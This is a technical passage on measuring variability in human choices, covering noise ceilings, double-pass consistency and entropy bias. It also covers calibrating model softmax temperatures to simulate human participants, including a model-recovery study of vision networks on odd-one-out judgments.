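When 90% of answers favour one option and 10% the other, people may hold stable but differing opinions, or each person may waver between the options. Collecting one answer per person can't distinguish these cases, however many people take part. The difference doesn't matter to a researcher forecasting a stranger's answer, but it matters a great deal to one simulating participants. Drawing every answer independently from the 90 to 10 split produces simulated participants who contradict themselves on 18% of repeated items. If the real people hold stable opinions, no single temperature can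 fix this, because lowering it enough to make each simulated participant consistent would also remove the minority from the pooled answers.

Most real groups lie between these extremes. Suppose person $j$ chooses the popular option on an item with probability $p_j$, and the answers are independent given these probabilities. Then

$$\text{agreement with oneself} = \text{agreement between people} + 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p_j)$$

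where the variance is taken over people. If half of the people always choose the popular option and the other half choose it 80% of the time, the average is again 90% and the variance is 0.01. People then agree with themselves 84% of the time and with each other 82% of the time, so nearly all the variability is wavering. With stable opinions, the variance is 0.09 and the difference is the full 18 percentage points.

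Entropy splits in the same way, and the formula that divided the entropy of several networks' average prediction into two parts also works for several people. The first part is the average entropy of each person's own choices, and the second measures how far individuals differ from the group. All 0.325 nats come from the first part if everyone wavers, and from the second if opinions are stable.

### Agreement, entropy and the noise ceiling

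Pairwise agreement is the probability that two people give the same answer to an item. If people choose option $k$ with probability $P_k$, it is

$$A = \sum_k P_k^2$$

which gives $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$ in the running example. With $n$ answers to an item, of which $n_k$ are for option $k$, researchers can estimate it by counting the pairs that match:

$$\hat A = \frac{\sum_k n_k(n_k - 1)}{n(n-1)}$$

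Nine answers for one option and one for the other form 45 pairs, of which 36 match, so the estimate is 0.80.

Entropy measures the same spread on a different scale, and with more than two options it can rank items differently from agreement. Suppose people split evenly between two of three options on one item, while on another two thirds choose one option and a sixth choose each of the others. Agreement is 0.50 on both items, but entropy is 0.69 nats on the first and 0.87 nats on the second because it gives more weight to rare answers.

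A noise ceiling is the best accuracy any model could reach in predicting individual answers. A model that receives the item but no information about the person is most accurate when it always predicts the most popular option. The ceiling for one item is therefore the largest $P_k$, and the ceiling for many items is the average of their largest $P_k$ values. In the running example, the ceiling is 0.90.

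Researchers don't know the most popular option for certain, so they estimate it from the other participants. They leave out one person, predict that person's answer from the majority of the rest, and repeat this for everyone. With many people, the majority is almost always right and the estimate approaches 0.90. (When people pick the odd one out of three images, where guessing would score 33%, the ceiling is about 67.8%.)

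Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial Stimuli*, applied the leave-one-out idea to ratings instead of choices. They made images on which neural networks disagreed about which handwritten digit was present, and asked 30 people to rate how probable each digit was. The lower bound on the ceiling was the average correlation between one person's ratings and the mean rating of the other 29. The upper bound was the highest average correlation that any set of predictions could reach with these 30 people. None of their nine models reached even the lower bound, so all of them failed to explain something that people have in common.

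### Asking the same person twice

In a double-pass experiment, a person responds to the same items twice, usually without knowing it. Double-pass consistency is the share of items on which the two answers match. In the running example, this consistency is 0.82 if everyone wavers.

Sanborn and colleagues cite a review which found that people reversed their preference about 25% of the time when they chose again between two gambles with similar expected values. Some of these reversals could come from a lasting change in preference, because people drift towards safer options as they repeat such choices. After an analysis allowed for this drift, more than 14% of repeated choices were still inconsistent.

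People are far more consistent when one gamble is plainly better. Suppose one offers a 15% chance of £30 and a 10% chance of £10, and the other a 10% chance of £30 and a 15% chance of £10. The first gives at least as good a chance of winning any given amount or more. In two studies of such pairs, people chose inconsistently only 2.4% and 5.5% of the time. A softmax over expected values has trouble explaining this consistency, because the two gambles differ by only £1 in expected value and it treats them like any other pair that differs by £1.

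One solution is a random preference model, in which a person draws a new way of valuing money for each choice and then follows it exactly. As long as they always value more money above less, they will always choose a clearly better gamble, but they may choose either one when the two are close. A researcher could still fit a softmax to choices that follow this model and get a temperature, but the temperature would change with the kind of gamble.

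Double-pass consistency can be misleading. It rises if people remember their first answer and repeat it, and falls if they are still learning and change their answers for good reasons. Sanborn and colleagues report that the noise in people's judgments is correlated over long stretches of time, so items repeated within a minute may get more similar answers than items repeated a week apart.

### How accurate could the best model be?

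Double-pass consistency limits how well any model can predict a person, but does not fix the limit exactly. Neri (2015), in *The Elementary Operations of Human Vision Are Not Reducible to Template-Matching*, gives the bounds, which he credits to earlier work. If a person facing two options gives the same answer twice on a share $x$ of items, the accuracy of the best possible model lies between

$$x \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{1 + \sqrt{2x - 1}}{2}$$

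With $x = 0.82$, the bounds are 0.82 and 0.90.

The bounds follow from a short calculation. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the person gives their more usual answer to item $i$, and let $d_i = 2p_i - 1$. This is 0 for a coin flip and 1 for complete consistency. The person's two answers match with probability $p_i^2 + (1-p_i)^2 = (1 + d_i^2)/2$. The best model always names the more usual answer and is right with probability $p_i = (1 + d_i)/2$. Averaged over items,

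$$x = \frac{1 + \overline{d^2}}{2}, \qquad \text{best accuracy} = \frac{1 + \overline{d}}{2}$$

Consistency therefore determines the average of $d^2$, but accuracy depends on the average of $d$. Because $d$ is between 0 and 1, its average lies between the average of $d^2$ and the square root of that average, which gives the two bounds.

The best model's accuracy reaches the upper bound when the person is equally consistent on every item. In the running example, the person gives their more usual answer with probability 0.9 on every item, so the best model is right 90% of the time. Accuracy reaches the lower bound when every item is either completely clear to the person or a coin flip. With 64% clear items and 36% coin flips, the person repeats their answer on $0.64 + 0.18 = 0.82$ of items, and the best model is right on the same fraction.

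Real sets of items usually fall in between. In an earlier example, half the items had a 95 to 5 split and the other half had a 65 to 35 split. If these are one person's probabilities, consistency is 0.725 and the best accuracy is 0.80, which lies between the bounds of 0.725 and 0.835. For the pairs of similar gambles, which had 25% reversals, the bounds are 0.75 and 0.85.

The same algebra applies to two different people if we replace consistency with the agreement between them. It then gives limits on the accuracy of a model that doesn't know who is answering. If each person's opinions are stable, these limits are still 0.82 and 0.90 in the running example, while the double-pass bounds are both 1.

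The bounds also show how much of a model's error comes from the model rather than from noise in people's answers. The model in the running example matches 74% of answers. The best possible model would match at least 82%, so at least 8 of the 26 percentage points of error come from the model. The best model would in fact match 90%, so the true figure is 16 points. Repeated answers bound the noise without any model, whereas Ger and colleagues needed a flexible network to do so.

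A model can predict choices as well as the bounds require and still describe the process wrongly, as Neri's test of a simple model of vision shows. People saw two brief noisy images and chose the one that contained a faint striped patch. The second half of each double-pass block repeated the trials of the first half in a new order. The model compared each image with a template, an internal picture of the target, and chose the better match. Its agreement with people fell within the range that the bounds allow for the best model, but a single template could not explain the results for four kinds of visual noise. To explain them, Neri needed a model that also adjusts its response to the overall strength of the signal.

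### Separating bias from noise with hidden repetitions

Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues (2016), in *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality*, used repeated trials to separate consistent errors from random variability in people's choices. Participants watched a rapid sequence of 2 to 16 striped patterns, called cards, and said which of two or three decks the sequence came from. Each deck favoured a certain tilt, but the decks overlapped a great deal. The best strategy is to work out how strongly each card supports each deck, add up this evidence and choose the deck with the highest total.

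People did worse than this. The shortfall could arise in perceiving the tilts, in weighing and adding the evidence, or in the final choice. A softmax puts all the randomness in the final choice, and Drugowitsch and colleagues included it as one of their candidate explanations. They note that, in their model, the softmax is equivalent to adding a fixed amount of Gaussian noise to each deck's total.

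The length of the sequence distinguishes these explanations. Noise in the final choice enters once, so it should be the same after 2 cards as after 16, whereas noise in handling each card accumulates. The variability in people's choices grew almost in proportion to the number of cards, which rules out the final choice as the main source. Poor eyesight was also an implausible source, because it would have required people to misjudge tilts by about 20 degrees, and in a direct test of perception they could tell apart tilts that differed by 2.4 degrees. In the combined model of the two-deck task, weighing and adding evidence accounted for 89% of the variability in one experiment and 96% in another.

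A softmax can still fit such data, but its temperature will depend on the task. If the noise variance grows in proportion to the number of cards, a model that attributes all the noise to the final choice will need about twice the temperature for 16 cards as for 4.

In a third experiment, the researchers tested whether people weighed the evidence randomly or with a consistent bias. They showed every sequence again later in the session without telling participants, none of whom reported noticing. A stable bias, such as giving too much weight to the latest cards, pushes a person towards the same answer both times, while random fluctuations push in unrelated directions. Bias alone would have made people repeat every answer, and random fluctuations alone would have made them less consistent than they were, so both contributed to the shortfall.

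Drugowitsch and colleagues fitted the two contributions to the pairs of answers. Stable biases accounted for 33% of the shortfall with two decks and 37% with three. The rest was random, and nearly all of it arose in the weighing of evidence. The researchers didn't need to know what the biases were, because any stable bias repeats. They also added known biases to their model, including too much weight for recent cards and for tilts near the vertical or horizontal. These explained 72% of the stable part with two decks and 46% with three. An analyst using even this improved model would mistake the rest of the stable part for noise.

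The method would count a bias that changed slowly during the session as random, because the bias would not repeat itself. The researchers checked for this by comparing pairs of trials that were close together with pairs that were far apart, and the first half of the experiment with the second. The split was about the same in each case. It describes departures from the ideal strategy in one laboratory task, with 18 participants in the final analysis, so there is no reason to expect the same two thirds for survey answers or photographs. The method itself would work for any items that people can see twice without recognising them.

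### Do people choose in proportion to their beliefs?

Suppose someone thinks that answer A is 70% likely to be correct. They could always choose A, or choose it 70% of the time. The second strategy is called posterior probability matching. It is equivalent to a softmax with a temperature of 1 whose logits are the logarithms of the probabilities the person assigns to the answers. Sampling answers from a calibrated model simulates participants who use this strategy, with the model's probabilities in place of their own.

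Matching is less accurate than always choosing the likelier answer. If someone believes A is 70% likely to be right and that belief is accurate, always choosing A is correct 70% of the time, while matching is correct $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$ of the time. Matching also makes people inconsistent. A matcher who is very unsure chooses almost at random, so their two answers to the same item agree only about half the time. Someone who always picks the likelier answer can be just as unsure and still give the same answer each time.

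*Posterior Probability Matching and Human Perceptual Decision Making* (Murray, Patel and Yee, 2015) tested this difference with a double-pass experiment, in which observers judged the same images twice. Observers saw a faint black disc and a faint white disc in visual noise, one after the other, and reported the order. The researchers used each observer's accuracy and consistency to calculate the ratio of internal noise, which varies between viewings, to image noise, which was the same in both. For an observer who picks the likelier answer, this ratio should not depend on how hard the task is. For a matcher with no other source of noise, it should fall from 1.89 when 58% of answers are correct to 0.93 when 75% are.

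Three practised observers each completed almost 10,000 trials. Their ratios stayed roughly constant, and on the hardest trials they were more consistent than any matcher could be. Murray and colleagues also compared matching with earlier measurements of efficiency, which is how well people use the information in an image relative to a perfect observer. People judging symmetry had reached 50% efficiency with 60% of their answers correct, while a matcher with that accuracy can reach at most 26% efficiency.

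The result for beginners was less clear. Murray and colleagues tested 22 unpractised observers on 500 trials each and dropped one whose answers were too noisy to analyse. For 17 of the other 21, the ratio rose less on hard trials than it would for a matcher with no other noise. But when the researchers added some internal noise to the matcher, only 10 of the 21 fell below its prediction, which is what chance would produce. Beginners may therefore be matching or simply noisy.

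Murray and colleagues suggest that matching is more likely when people see an item clearly but its meaning is ambiguous than when the item is hard to see. Many of the items that researchers give to language models are ambiguous in this way, so the evidence from practised observers of faint discs may not apply to them.

### Biases in small samples

All these measures need several answers to each item, and some of them are biased when there are few answers. Entropy, for example, is underestimated on average. If ten people answer an item on which the true split is 90 to 10, there is a 35% chance that they all choose the popular option, which makes the estimated entropy zero. The average estimate across groups of ten is 0.267 nats, compared with a true entropy of 0.325 nats.

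There is a simple approximation for the size of this bias. The estimated share $\hat P_k$ has a variance of $P_k(1-P_k)/n$, and the term $-P_k \ln P_k$ in the entropy has a second derivative of $-1/P_k$. To second order, random errors in the shares therefore lower the expected entropy by

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_k \frac{1}{P_k} \cdot \frac{P_k(1-P_k)}{n} = \frac{K-1}{2n}$$

With two options and ten answers, this is 0.05 nats, close to the actual 0.058. Researchers can add it back to their estimate. $K$ should count only the options that people sometimes choose, and the approximation is poor if people choose some of those options very rarely.

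With ChaosNLI's three labels and 100 answers per item, the bias is only about 0.01 nats. With about 51 answers per photograph, as in CIFAR-10H, it would be 0.09 nats if people sometimes chose each of the ten categories, though on most photographs they use far fewer. Adding more items doesn't reduce the bias, because the error has the same sign on each of them. Researchers comparing people with a model can avoid the problem by drawing the same number of answers from the model and estimating both entropies in the same way.

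Agreement has a similar bias if researchers square the observed shares, since this also pairs each answer with itself. With ten answers, the estimate averages 0.838 instead of 0.82. Counting only pairs of different people, as in the formula above, removes the bias.

A leave-one-out ceiling is also too low, which makes people look less predictable than they are. The majority of a small group sometimes favours the wrong option. If it favours the popular option with probability $q$, and a share $p$ of people choose that option, the estimated ceiling is on average $qp + (1-q)(1-p)$:

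| Share choosing the popular option | 9 other people | 29 other people | 99 other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

The bias disappears on items with a clear favourite but is considerable on close ones. With 29 other voters and a 60 to 40 split, the majority favours the less popular option about 14% of the time, and the estimated ceiling is 0.57 instead of 0.60. A good model could score above 0.57 and so seem to predict people better than is possible. Including the left-out person's own answer in the majority makes the estimate too high, about 0.61 for a group of 30. The true value lies between the two estimates, as it does between the two bounds of Golan and colleagues.

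Double-pass consistency is unbiased but imprecise when few items are repeated. If a person repeats 50 items and the true consistency is 0.82, the standard error is 0.054. An estimate one standard error below or above the true value would put Neri's upper bound at 0.86 or 0.93.

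## Matching the human noise ceiling: the odd-one-out study

In the running example, artificial participants are as consistent as real ones when the top choice has a probability of 0.90, however often the model is wrong. Avitan and Golan applied the same idea to 20 vision networks. They used model recovery to test whether the usual way of comparing such networks with people can identify the right one. They simulated choices from one network, analysed them as if people had made them, and checked whether that network ranked first. The result depends on how noisy the simulated choices are, so they needed a temperature that would reproduce the noise in human choices.

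### The odd-one-out task

The human data come from THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. On each trial, a participant sees three photographs side by side and clicks on the odd one out. The answer is obvious for some triplets, such as a cat, a dog and a candelabra, and ambiguous for others, such as a knife, a table and a candelabra (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022, *Human alignment of neural network representations*).

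*THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) describes the full set of 4.70 million judgments, which 12,340 online workers made in batches of 20. The instructions did not explain what makes an object the odd one out, so workers could judge by colour, use, size or anything else. The 1,854 photographs can form 1.06 billion triplets, far too many to show each one to several people. To measure disagreement, Hebart and colleagues therefore had many people judge the same 1,000 triplets, and repeated this with two other sets of 1,000.

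### From similarities to choice probabilities

A vision network converts each photograph into a list of numbers, its representation. In the networks that Avitan and Golan used, these lists had between 512 and 4,096 numbers. If $X$ is the table with one such list per row and $W$ is a square matrix of adjustable weights, the similarities between all pairs of photographs are

$$S = (XW)(XW)^\top$$

The entry $S_{ab}$ is the inner product of the transformed lists for photographs $a$ and $b$. Whichever photograph lies outside the most similar pair is the network's choice of odd one out. A softmax turns this rule into probabilities:

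$$P(a \text{ is the odd one out}) = \frac{e^{S_{bc}/T}}{e^{S_{ab}/T} + e^{S_{ac}/T} + e^{S_{bc}/T}}$$

The logit for each photograph is therefore the similarity between the other two. Suppose the cat and the dog have a similarity of 3, and each has a similarity of 1 to the candelabra. The candelabra is then the odd one out with probability 0.79 at a temperature of 1 and 0.58 at a temperature of 2.

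With no adjustment at all, meaning that $W$ is the identity matrix, the 20 networks matched 43% of human answers on average, compared with 33% for guessing. Muttenthaler and colleagues had found that fitting $W$ to human answers improves such predictions a great deal, and Avitan and Golan followed their method, known as linear probing. They chose the $W$ that minimised the negative log-likelihood of about 4.5 million judgments plus a penalty for large changes. The penalty pulls $W$ towards a multiple of the identity matrix, so a network under a very heavy penalty keeps its original similarities. (Muttenthaler and colleagues' penalty pulled $W$ towards zero, which would make all three answers equally likely.)

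After fitting, the networks matched an average of 55% of answers on photographs not used for fitting. The most accurate, at 59.6%, was a version of CLIP, which had learned to match pictures with captions. The least accurate, at 50.7%, was the image classifier Inception-ResNet-v2.

Avitan and Golan held $T$ constant during this fit, but the fit still adjusted the scale of the logits, because doubling every weight in $W$ quadruples every similarity. Apart from the effect of the penalty, each network's effective temperature after the fit was therefore about the one that maximises the likelihood of its training choices. The subsequent calibration changed that temperature.

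### Setting the temperature from the ceiling

Avitan and Golan first calculated a leave-one-out human noise ceiling from about 30 people's answers to each of 1,000 triplets, by predicting each person's answer from the majority answer of the others. If two options tied for the majority and the person had chosen one of them, that counted as half a match. The ceiling was 67.8%.

They then calculated the corresponding figure for each network. Its top choice on triplet $i$ has probability $\max_k p_{ik}(T)$, and the average over the same 1,000 triplets is

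$$C(T) = \frac{1}{1000}\sum_{i=1}^{1000} \max_k \, p_{ik}(T)$$

This is the network's own noise ceiling. The last step was to find the temperature that minimises $(0.678 - C(T))^2$.

There is exactly one such temperature, and it makes the squared difference zero. To see why, write $\beta = 1/T$ and differentiate the probability of the top choice on one triplet:

$$\frac{d\,p_{\max}}{d\beta} = p_{\max}\Bigl(z_{\max} - \sum_k p_k z_k\Bigr)$$

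The bracketed term is the highest logit minus the average logit of an option drawn from the network's probabilities. It is positive unless all three logits are equal, so every top-choice probability falls as the temperature rises, and so does their average. If no options tie for first place, the average falls from 1 towards one third, so it equals 0.678 at exactly one temperature.

The expectation consistency method of Clarté and colleagues sets the same average equal to each network's own accuracy. Avitan and Golan instead set it equal to the human ceiling, which is the same for all 20 networks. Their calibration does not use human answers to particular triplets.

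In the running example, the human ceiling is 0.90, so all three models of the same people would get a temperature of 0.46, whether they favour the popular option on 100%, 80% or 60% of items. Simulated participants from any of the three models would agree with each other 82% of the time, as people do. With the likelihood-fitted temperature, simulated participants from the worst model agreed only 51.3% of the time.

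### Why model recovery needs equal noise

If Avitan and Golan had kept the likelihood-fitted temperatures, the less accurate networks would have generated noisier data. A failure to recover one of these networks could then have meant either that its representations were hard to tell apart from those of other networks or that its data were too noisy for the analysis to work.

A rough calculation indicates the size of this problem. For image classifiers, likelihood-fitted temperatures give an average top-choice probability close to the accuracy. If the same holds here, that probability would be about 0.596 for CLIP and 0.507 for Inception-ResNet-v2. Suppose that a network's top-choice probability is the same on every triplet, that it divides the rest equally between the other two options, and that a rival network makes a different top choice on a small share of triplets. On those triplets,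 answers simulated from the first network match its top choice more often than the rival's. The smaller this difference, the more test triplets it takes to distinguish the two networks.

| Temperature of the generating network | Top-choice probability | Lead on disputed triplets | Test triplets needed (relative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any network, matched to the human ceiling | 0.678 | 52 points | 1 |
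| CLIP, matched to its accuracy | 0.596 | 39 points | 1.6 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, matched to its accuracy | 0.507 | 26 points | 3.5 |

With temperatures matched to accuracy, recognising Inception-ResNet-v2 would take more than twice as many test triplets as recognising CLIP, even if their representations were equally distinctive. All the data would also be noisier than human data, so the study would underestimate how well the analysis works on real answers. (The accuracies in the table are for new photographs. On photographs that the networks had used for fitting they would be somewhat higher, and the differences from the human ceiling smaller.)

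Avitan and Golan did not repeat the study with likelihood-fitted temperatures. The argument for their calibration is sound, but its effect on the recovery rates is unmeasured.

### How often the right network came out best

For each simulation, Avitan and Golan drew random triplets that were not in the human dataset and sampled one answer to each from the generating network. They then fitted all 20 networks to these answers, including the one that had generated them. Each fit started from an identity matrix and did not use the weights that had produced the data. The winner was the network that best predicted simulated answers about photographs left out of the fitting, averaged over three ways of dividing the photographs.

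For each amount of training data, each of the 20 networks generated data for 30 random draws of triplets, making 600 simulations. Avitan and Golan used 18 amounts, from 50 to 4.2 million triplets, for a total of 10,800 simulations. Picking a network at random would be right 5% of the time.

| Training triplets | Simulations in which the right network came out best |
|---|---|
| A few thousand | below 20% |
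| 100,000 | below 50% |
| 4.2 million | below 80% |

Recovery improved as the data grew but levelled off before reaching 80%. So a typical experiment with 100,000 trials would select the wrong network more often than the right one, even though the right one is among the candidates and the noise is close to the human level.

Networks with longer representations have more weights to fit, which might have given them an unfair advantage. Avitan and Golan therefore gave every network the same number of weights by reducing each representation to its 500 most important directions, but recovery did not improve.

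They also added ten networks, most of them trained on pictures and text together, which brought the number of candidates to 30. Recovery then levelled off near 70%. The analysis was poor even at identifying the type of network. With 4.2 million training triplets, the best predictor had the same kind of training objective as the generating network in 73.7% of simulations, although there were only three kinds. It had the same type of architecture in 70.3%, although the only two types were convolutional networks and vision transformers.

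### Which networks the analysis confused

The errors were systematic, with CLIP often ranking first on data that other networks had generated. When Avitan and Golan ranked all 20 candidates on each network's data, four networks had an average rank worse than second on their own data.

Some networks often failed to be the best predictor of the data they had generated. They included EfficientNet B7, NASNet Large and Inception-ResNet-v2, three of the four networks that predicted human choices least well. With temperatures fitted by likelihood, these networks would also have generated some of the noisiest data, making it impossible to tell whether noise or representation caused the failures. Extra noise is an unlikely explanation here because all 20 networks had the same noise ceiling.

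Avitan and Golan looked for the causes in the geometry of the representations, meaning the distances between all pairs of photographs. For each network, they measured how much fitting $W$ to human judgments had changed this geometry, on a scale where zero means no change. The change was 0.17 for CLIP and 0.62 for Inception-ResNet-v2. They then used a regression across 11,400 comparisons to relate properties like this one to the generating network's lead over each rival.

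Networks that had shifted a lot were harder to identify as the source of their own data and less likely to be mistaken for the source of another network's data. This may be because every candidate starts from its original representation and the penalty discourages large changes. A network whose data reflect a large shift has to relearn that shift from noisy answers about other photographs. CLIP starts out closer to the human similarities that all the generating networks imitate, so it needs to change less.

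The regression also linked poor recovery to high effective dimensionality, a measure of how many directions a representation uses. A representation that varies equally in ten directions and not at all in the others has an effective dimensionality of 10. After fitting, it was 16 for CLIP and 218 for EfficientNet B7. This finding is less secure than the one about shifts, because when Avitan and Golan used another measure of dimension instead, it had no significant effect, while the effects of the shifts remained. All the comparisons also involve the same 20 networks, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent comparisons would.

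### Accuracy against identifiability

Fitting brings different networks closer to people and so also closer to each other. To see whether a less flexible fit would keep them apart, Avitan and Golan repeated the study with restricted forms of $W$, using the same restriction to generate the data and to analyse them. A diagonal matrix can only stretch or shrink each number in a representation, and a narrow rectangular matrix compresses the representation into a few dimensions. The average accuracy of the 20 networks on human answers was as follows:

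| Adjustment | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 43.2% |
| Diagonal matrix | 49.4% |
| Matrix with 30 columns | 55.7% |
| Full square matrix | 55.5% |

The networks generally predicted people's choices better with more flexible fits, but the analysis recovered the correct network less often. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would choose a flexible fit, under which no network predicted people's choices significantly better than all the others. The extra flexibility of the full matrix did not, on average, improve accuracy over the matrix with 30 columns.

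Avitan and Golan suggest several ways to avoid this trade-off. One is to choose images on which the candidate networks disagree, as Golan and colleagues had done with handwritten digits. They also point out that success in a recovery study would not be enough to validate a comparison with people, because the true model is always one of the candidates in the simulations, whereas no existing network is the true model of human vision.

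### The same ceiling with different variability

Matching the ceiling fixes one average and leaves everything else about the variability free. Suppose that half of the triplets are easy, with 95.6% of people choosing the same photograph, and half are hard, with people splitting 40, 30 and 30. A network ranks the right photograph first every time but can't tell easy triplets from hard ones:

| | Top choice, easy triplets | Top choice, hard triplets | Noise ceiling | Two answers agree | Entropy |
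|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.956 | 0.400 | 0.678 | 63% | 0.65 nats |
| Network | 0.678 | 0.678 | 0.678 | 51% | 0.85 nats |

The ceilings are identical, but the simulated participants agree with each other less often than people do, and their answers have higher entropy. They are too random on the easy triplets and not random enough on the hard ones. A network whose confidence varied more than people's agreement does would produce simulated participants who agree too often overall. Avitan and Golan introduce their calibration by saying that two participants who judge the same triplet agree about two thirds of the time, but that figure is the rate of agreement with the majority. Agreement between two people can't be higher than this ceiling and is normally lower.

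The calibration therefore equalised noise across the 20 networks only on average. Two networks with the same noise ceiling can distribute their uncertainty differently across triplets. If a network is least certain on the triplets where competing networks predict different choices, its data will be harder to trace back to it.

### One simulated person instead of many

The ceiling of 67.8% comes from answers pooled over many people. Hebart and colleagues also showed some workers the same triplets twice within a session, and estimated a ceiling of 86.3% for predicting a person's answers from their own earlier ones. They describe this figure as an upper bound, because each triplet reappeared after only 16 to 20 others and people may have remembered their first answer. Even so, much of the variability in the pooled answers probably comes from stable differences between people in what they find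 similar.

Avitan and Golan's simulated participants have no such differences, because every answer is drawn independently from the same probabilities. Knowing who gave an answer would not help predict it, so the ceiling within a simulated person is still 67.8%. This matters less for model recovery than it would for a study of individuals, since nearly every triplet in the main dataset has only one answer.

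It may still make the recovery rates too optimistic. The real workers gave about 380 answers each on average, and a habit such as always choosing by colour affects all of a worker's answers. Answers related in this way usually carry less information than the same number of independent ones, so a real dataset may identify the right network less often than a simulated one of the same size.

### An exact average and an estimate from 29 votes

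Avitan and Golan write that their procedure "guarantees" that a ceiling estimated from simulated answers would match the human one on average, but this is not quite right, because the network's side of the equation uses its exact probabilities while the human side is estimated from the votes of about 29 other people. Such estimates are too low on average, especially on items without a clear favourite.

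On a hard triplet that splits 40, 30 and 30, the majority of 29 voters favours the most popular photograph only about 62% of the time, so the leave-one-out estimate is about 0.36 instead of 0.40. On easy triplets the error is practically zero. If a network gave its most likely answer a probability of 0.956 on half of the triplets and 0.40 on the other half, the exact average would be 0.678, as the calibration requires. But an experimenter who collected 30 simulated answers per triplet and analysed them like the human ones would get a ceiling of about 0.66. The temperature is therefore slightly too high, which makes the simulated answers slightly too random.

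The error in the actual study is probably small. Hebart and colleagues estimated the ceiling as the share of people who gave the most popular answer, which they note slightly overestimates it. Their estimates for the three sets of 1,000 triplets were 68.9%, 68.7% and 67.7%. For any one set of answers, a leave-one-out figure can't exceed this share, so the 67.8% presumably comes from one of the first two sets, and the true ceiling for that set probably lies between 67.8% and about 69%. If the logits of the two lower options were equal and their gap to the top option were the same on every triplet, raising the target from 67.8% to 68.9% would lower the temperature by 3% to 4%.

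The remedy is to estimate the network's ceiling in the same way as the human one. For each candidate temperature, the researcher simulates 30 voters per triplet, calculates the leave-one-out ceiling from their answers, and keeps the temperature at which it equals 67.8%. Both estimates then contain the same kind of error. If some triplets had 28 or 33 human answers, the researcher can simulate the same number of voters for those triplets.

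With three options, the researcher can calculate the expected ceiling exactly instead of estimating it from randomly simulated votes. Thirty votes can divide among three photographs in only 496 ways, so a computer can work out the probability of each. The expected ceiling is close to 1 at very low temperatures and approaches one third at very high ones, so a matching temperature always exists.

The corrected temperatures would make the simulated data a little less noisy and might raise the recovery rates slightly, but they are unlikely to explain why the rates stayed below 80%. At the largest size, each test used about half a million triplets, so random variation in the answers had little effect on the measured accuracies.

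## Other targets for the temperature and what each one costs

Avitan and Golan set the temperature to match the noise ceiling. Most other methods either minimise a proper score, such as negative log-likelihood (NLL), against people's answers, or make some statistic of the simulated answers, such as their mean entropy, equal to the same statistic of people's answers.

### Minimising a score against people's answers

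Researchers with many answers to each item often minimise the Kullback-Leibler divergence from people's response distribution to the model's probabilities. This gives the same temperature as minimising NLL, although it may sound closer to matching human variability because the model has to reproduce a whole spread of answers.

Suppose item $i$ has $n$ answers, of which a share $\hat P_{ik}$ are for option $k$, and the model gives that option probability $q_{ik}(T)$. The total log loss on the item's individual answers is

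$$-n\sum_k \hat P_{ik} \ln q_{ik}(T) = n\,\bigl[H(\hat P_i) + D(\hat P_i \,\|\, q_i(T))\bigr]$$

The entropy $H(\hat P_i)$ depends only on people's answers, so changing the temperature changes the loss and the divergence by the same amount, apart from the constant factor $n$, and both are lowest at the same $T$. This is why Tao and colleagues needed only one random answer per photograph to fit their image network's temperature. It also means that fitting to the full response distribution does not stop the model's errors from affecting the fitted temperature. In the running example, both methods give the top choice a probability of 0.74.

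The equivalence assumes that every item has the same number of answers. If one item has 100 answers and another has 10, NLL gives the first item ten times the weight, whereas an average divergence usually counts each item once. Having few answers per item makes the divergence too high, because the entropy of the observed shares is too low, but this error is the same at every temperature, so it does not move the minimum.

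The Brier score is also proper, and minimising it in the running example again gives a temperature of 0.74. When the gaps between logits vary, it can give a slightly different temperature from NLL because it penalises confident misses less. For the earlier model that is right on 70% of items with a gap of 1 and 80% of items with a gap of 3, minimising NLL gave a temperature of 1.94, and minimising the Brier score gives 1.83.

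Other distance measures can give different answers. If we reverse the divergence and measure from the model to people, the best probability in the running example is 0.79 instead of 0.74. The reversed divergence requires the full response distribution, and it is infinite if the model gives any probability to an option that nobody chose.

*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) suggests choosing the temperature that minimises total variation or another metric. Baan and colleagues used total variation as their distribution error. In the running example, total variation is lowest at exactly 0.90, the human level of consistency. This is because it behaves like a median, so the 80% of items on which the model is right determine where the minimum falls, however badly the model does on the rest.

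That match is not reliable. In the earlier example, people choose the popular option 95% of the time on half of the items and 65% on the other half, while the model always favours it by a logit gap of 1. Any model probability between 0.65 and 0.95 then gives the same total variation, 0.15, so temperatures from 0.34 to 1.62 are equally good by this measure.

### DevBench: a divergence with the temperature fitted

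Fitting a temperature by divergence is useful when the aim is to compare models with people, not to simulate people. Tan, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *DEVBENCH*, compared models that link images and text with children and adults. In their vocabulary task, for example, participants heard a word and chose the matching picture from four. The researchers obtained a logit from each model for every picture. They reasoned that these logits might be on a different scale from human responses, and so defined the score as

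$$D^* = \min_{\beta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D\bigl(P_i \,\|\, \mathrm{softmax}(\beta z_i)\bigr)$$

where $P_i$ is the human response distribution on trial $i$ and $z_i$ is the list of the model's logits. They fitted $\beta$ separately for each model and age group. For a baseline, they split the participants into two random groups many times and compared the groups with each other. Here are some of their results for the vocabulary task and a grammar task, in which participants matched a phrase or sentence to one of four pictures:

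| Compared with people | Vocabulary | Grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Another group of people | 0.091 | 0.028 |
| CLIP-large | 0.179 | 0.692 |
| BLIP | 0.193 | 0.576 |
| CVCL | 0.740 | 0.911 |
| Untrained network | 0.740 | 0.908 |

Fitting the temperature removes differences that come only from the scale of the logits, so a model can't score badly just because its developers trained it to be confident. The misfit that remains at the best temperature tended to be smaller for more accurate models.

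The score also has an upper limit, because the fit can always set $\beta$ to zero and make all the options equally likely. CVCL, a small model trained on head-camera video from one child, did no better than an untrained network on either task, so both were probably close to that limit. On a word-association task, all nine models and the untrained network scored 0.495, possibly because the best fit made all their probabilities almost uniform.

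Tan and colleagues caution that their measure assumes the logits are well calibrated to the model's true uncertainty, which is only partly the case. Their fitted temperatures would also be a poor choice for simulating children, because these temperatures compensate for each model's misfit.

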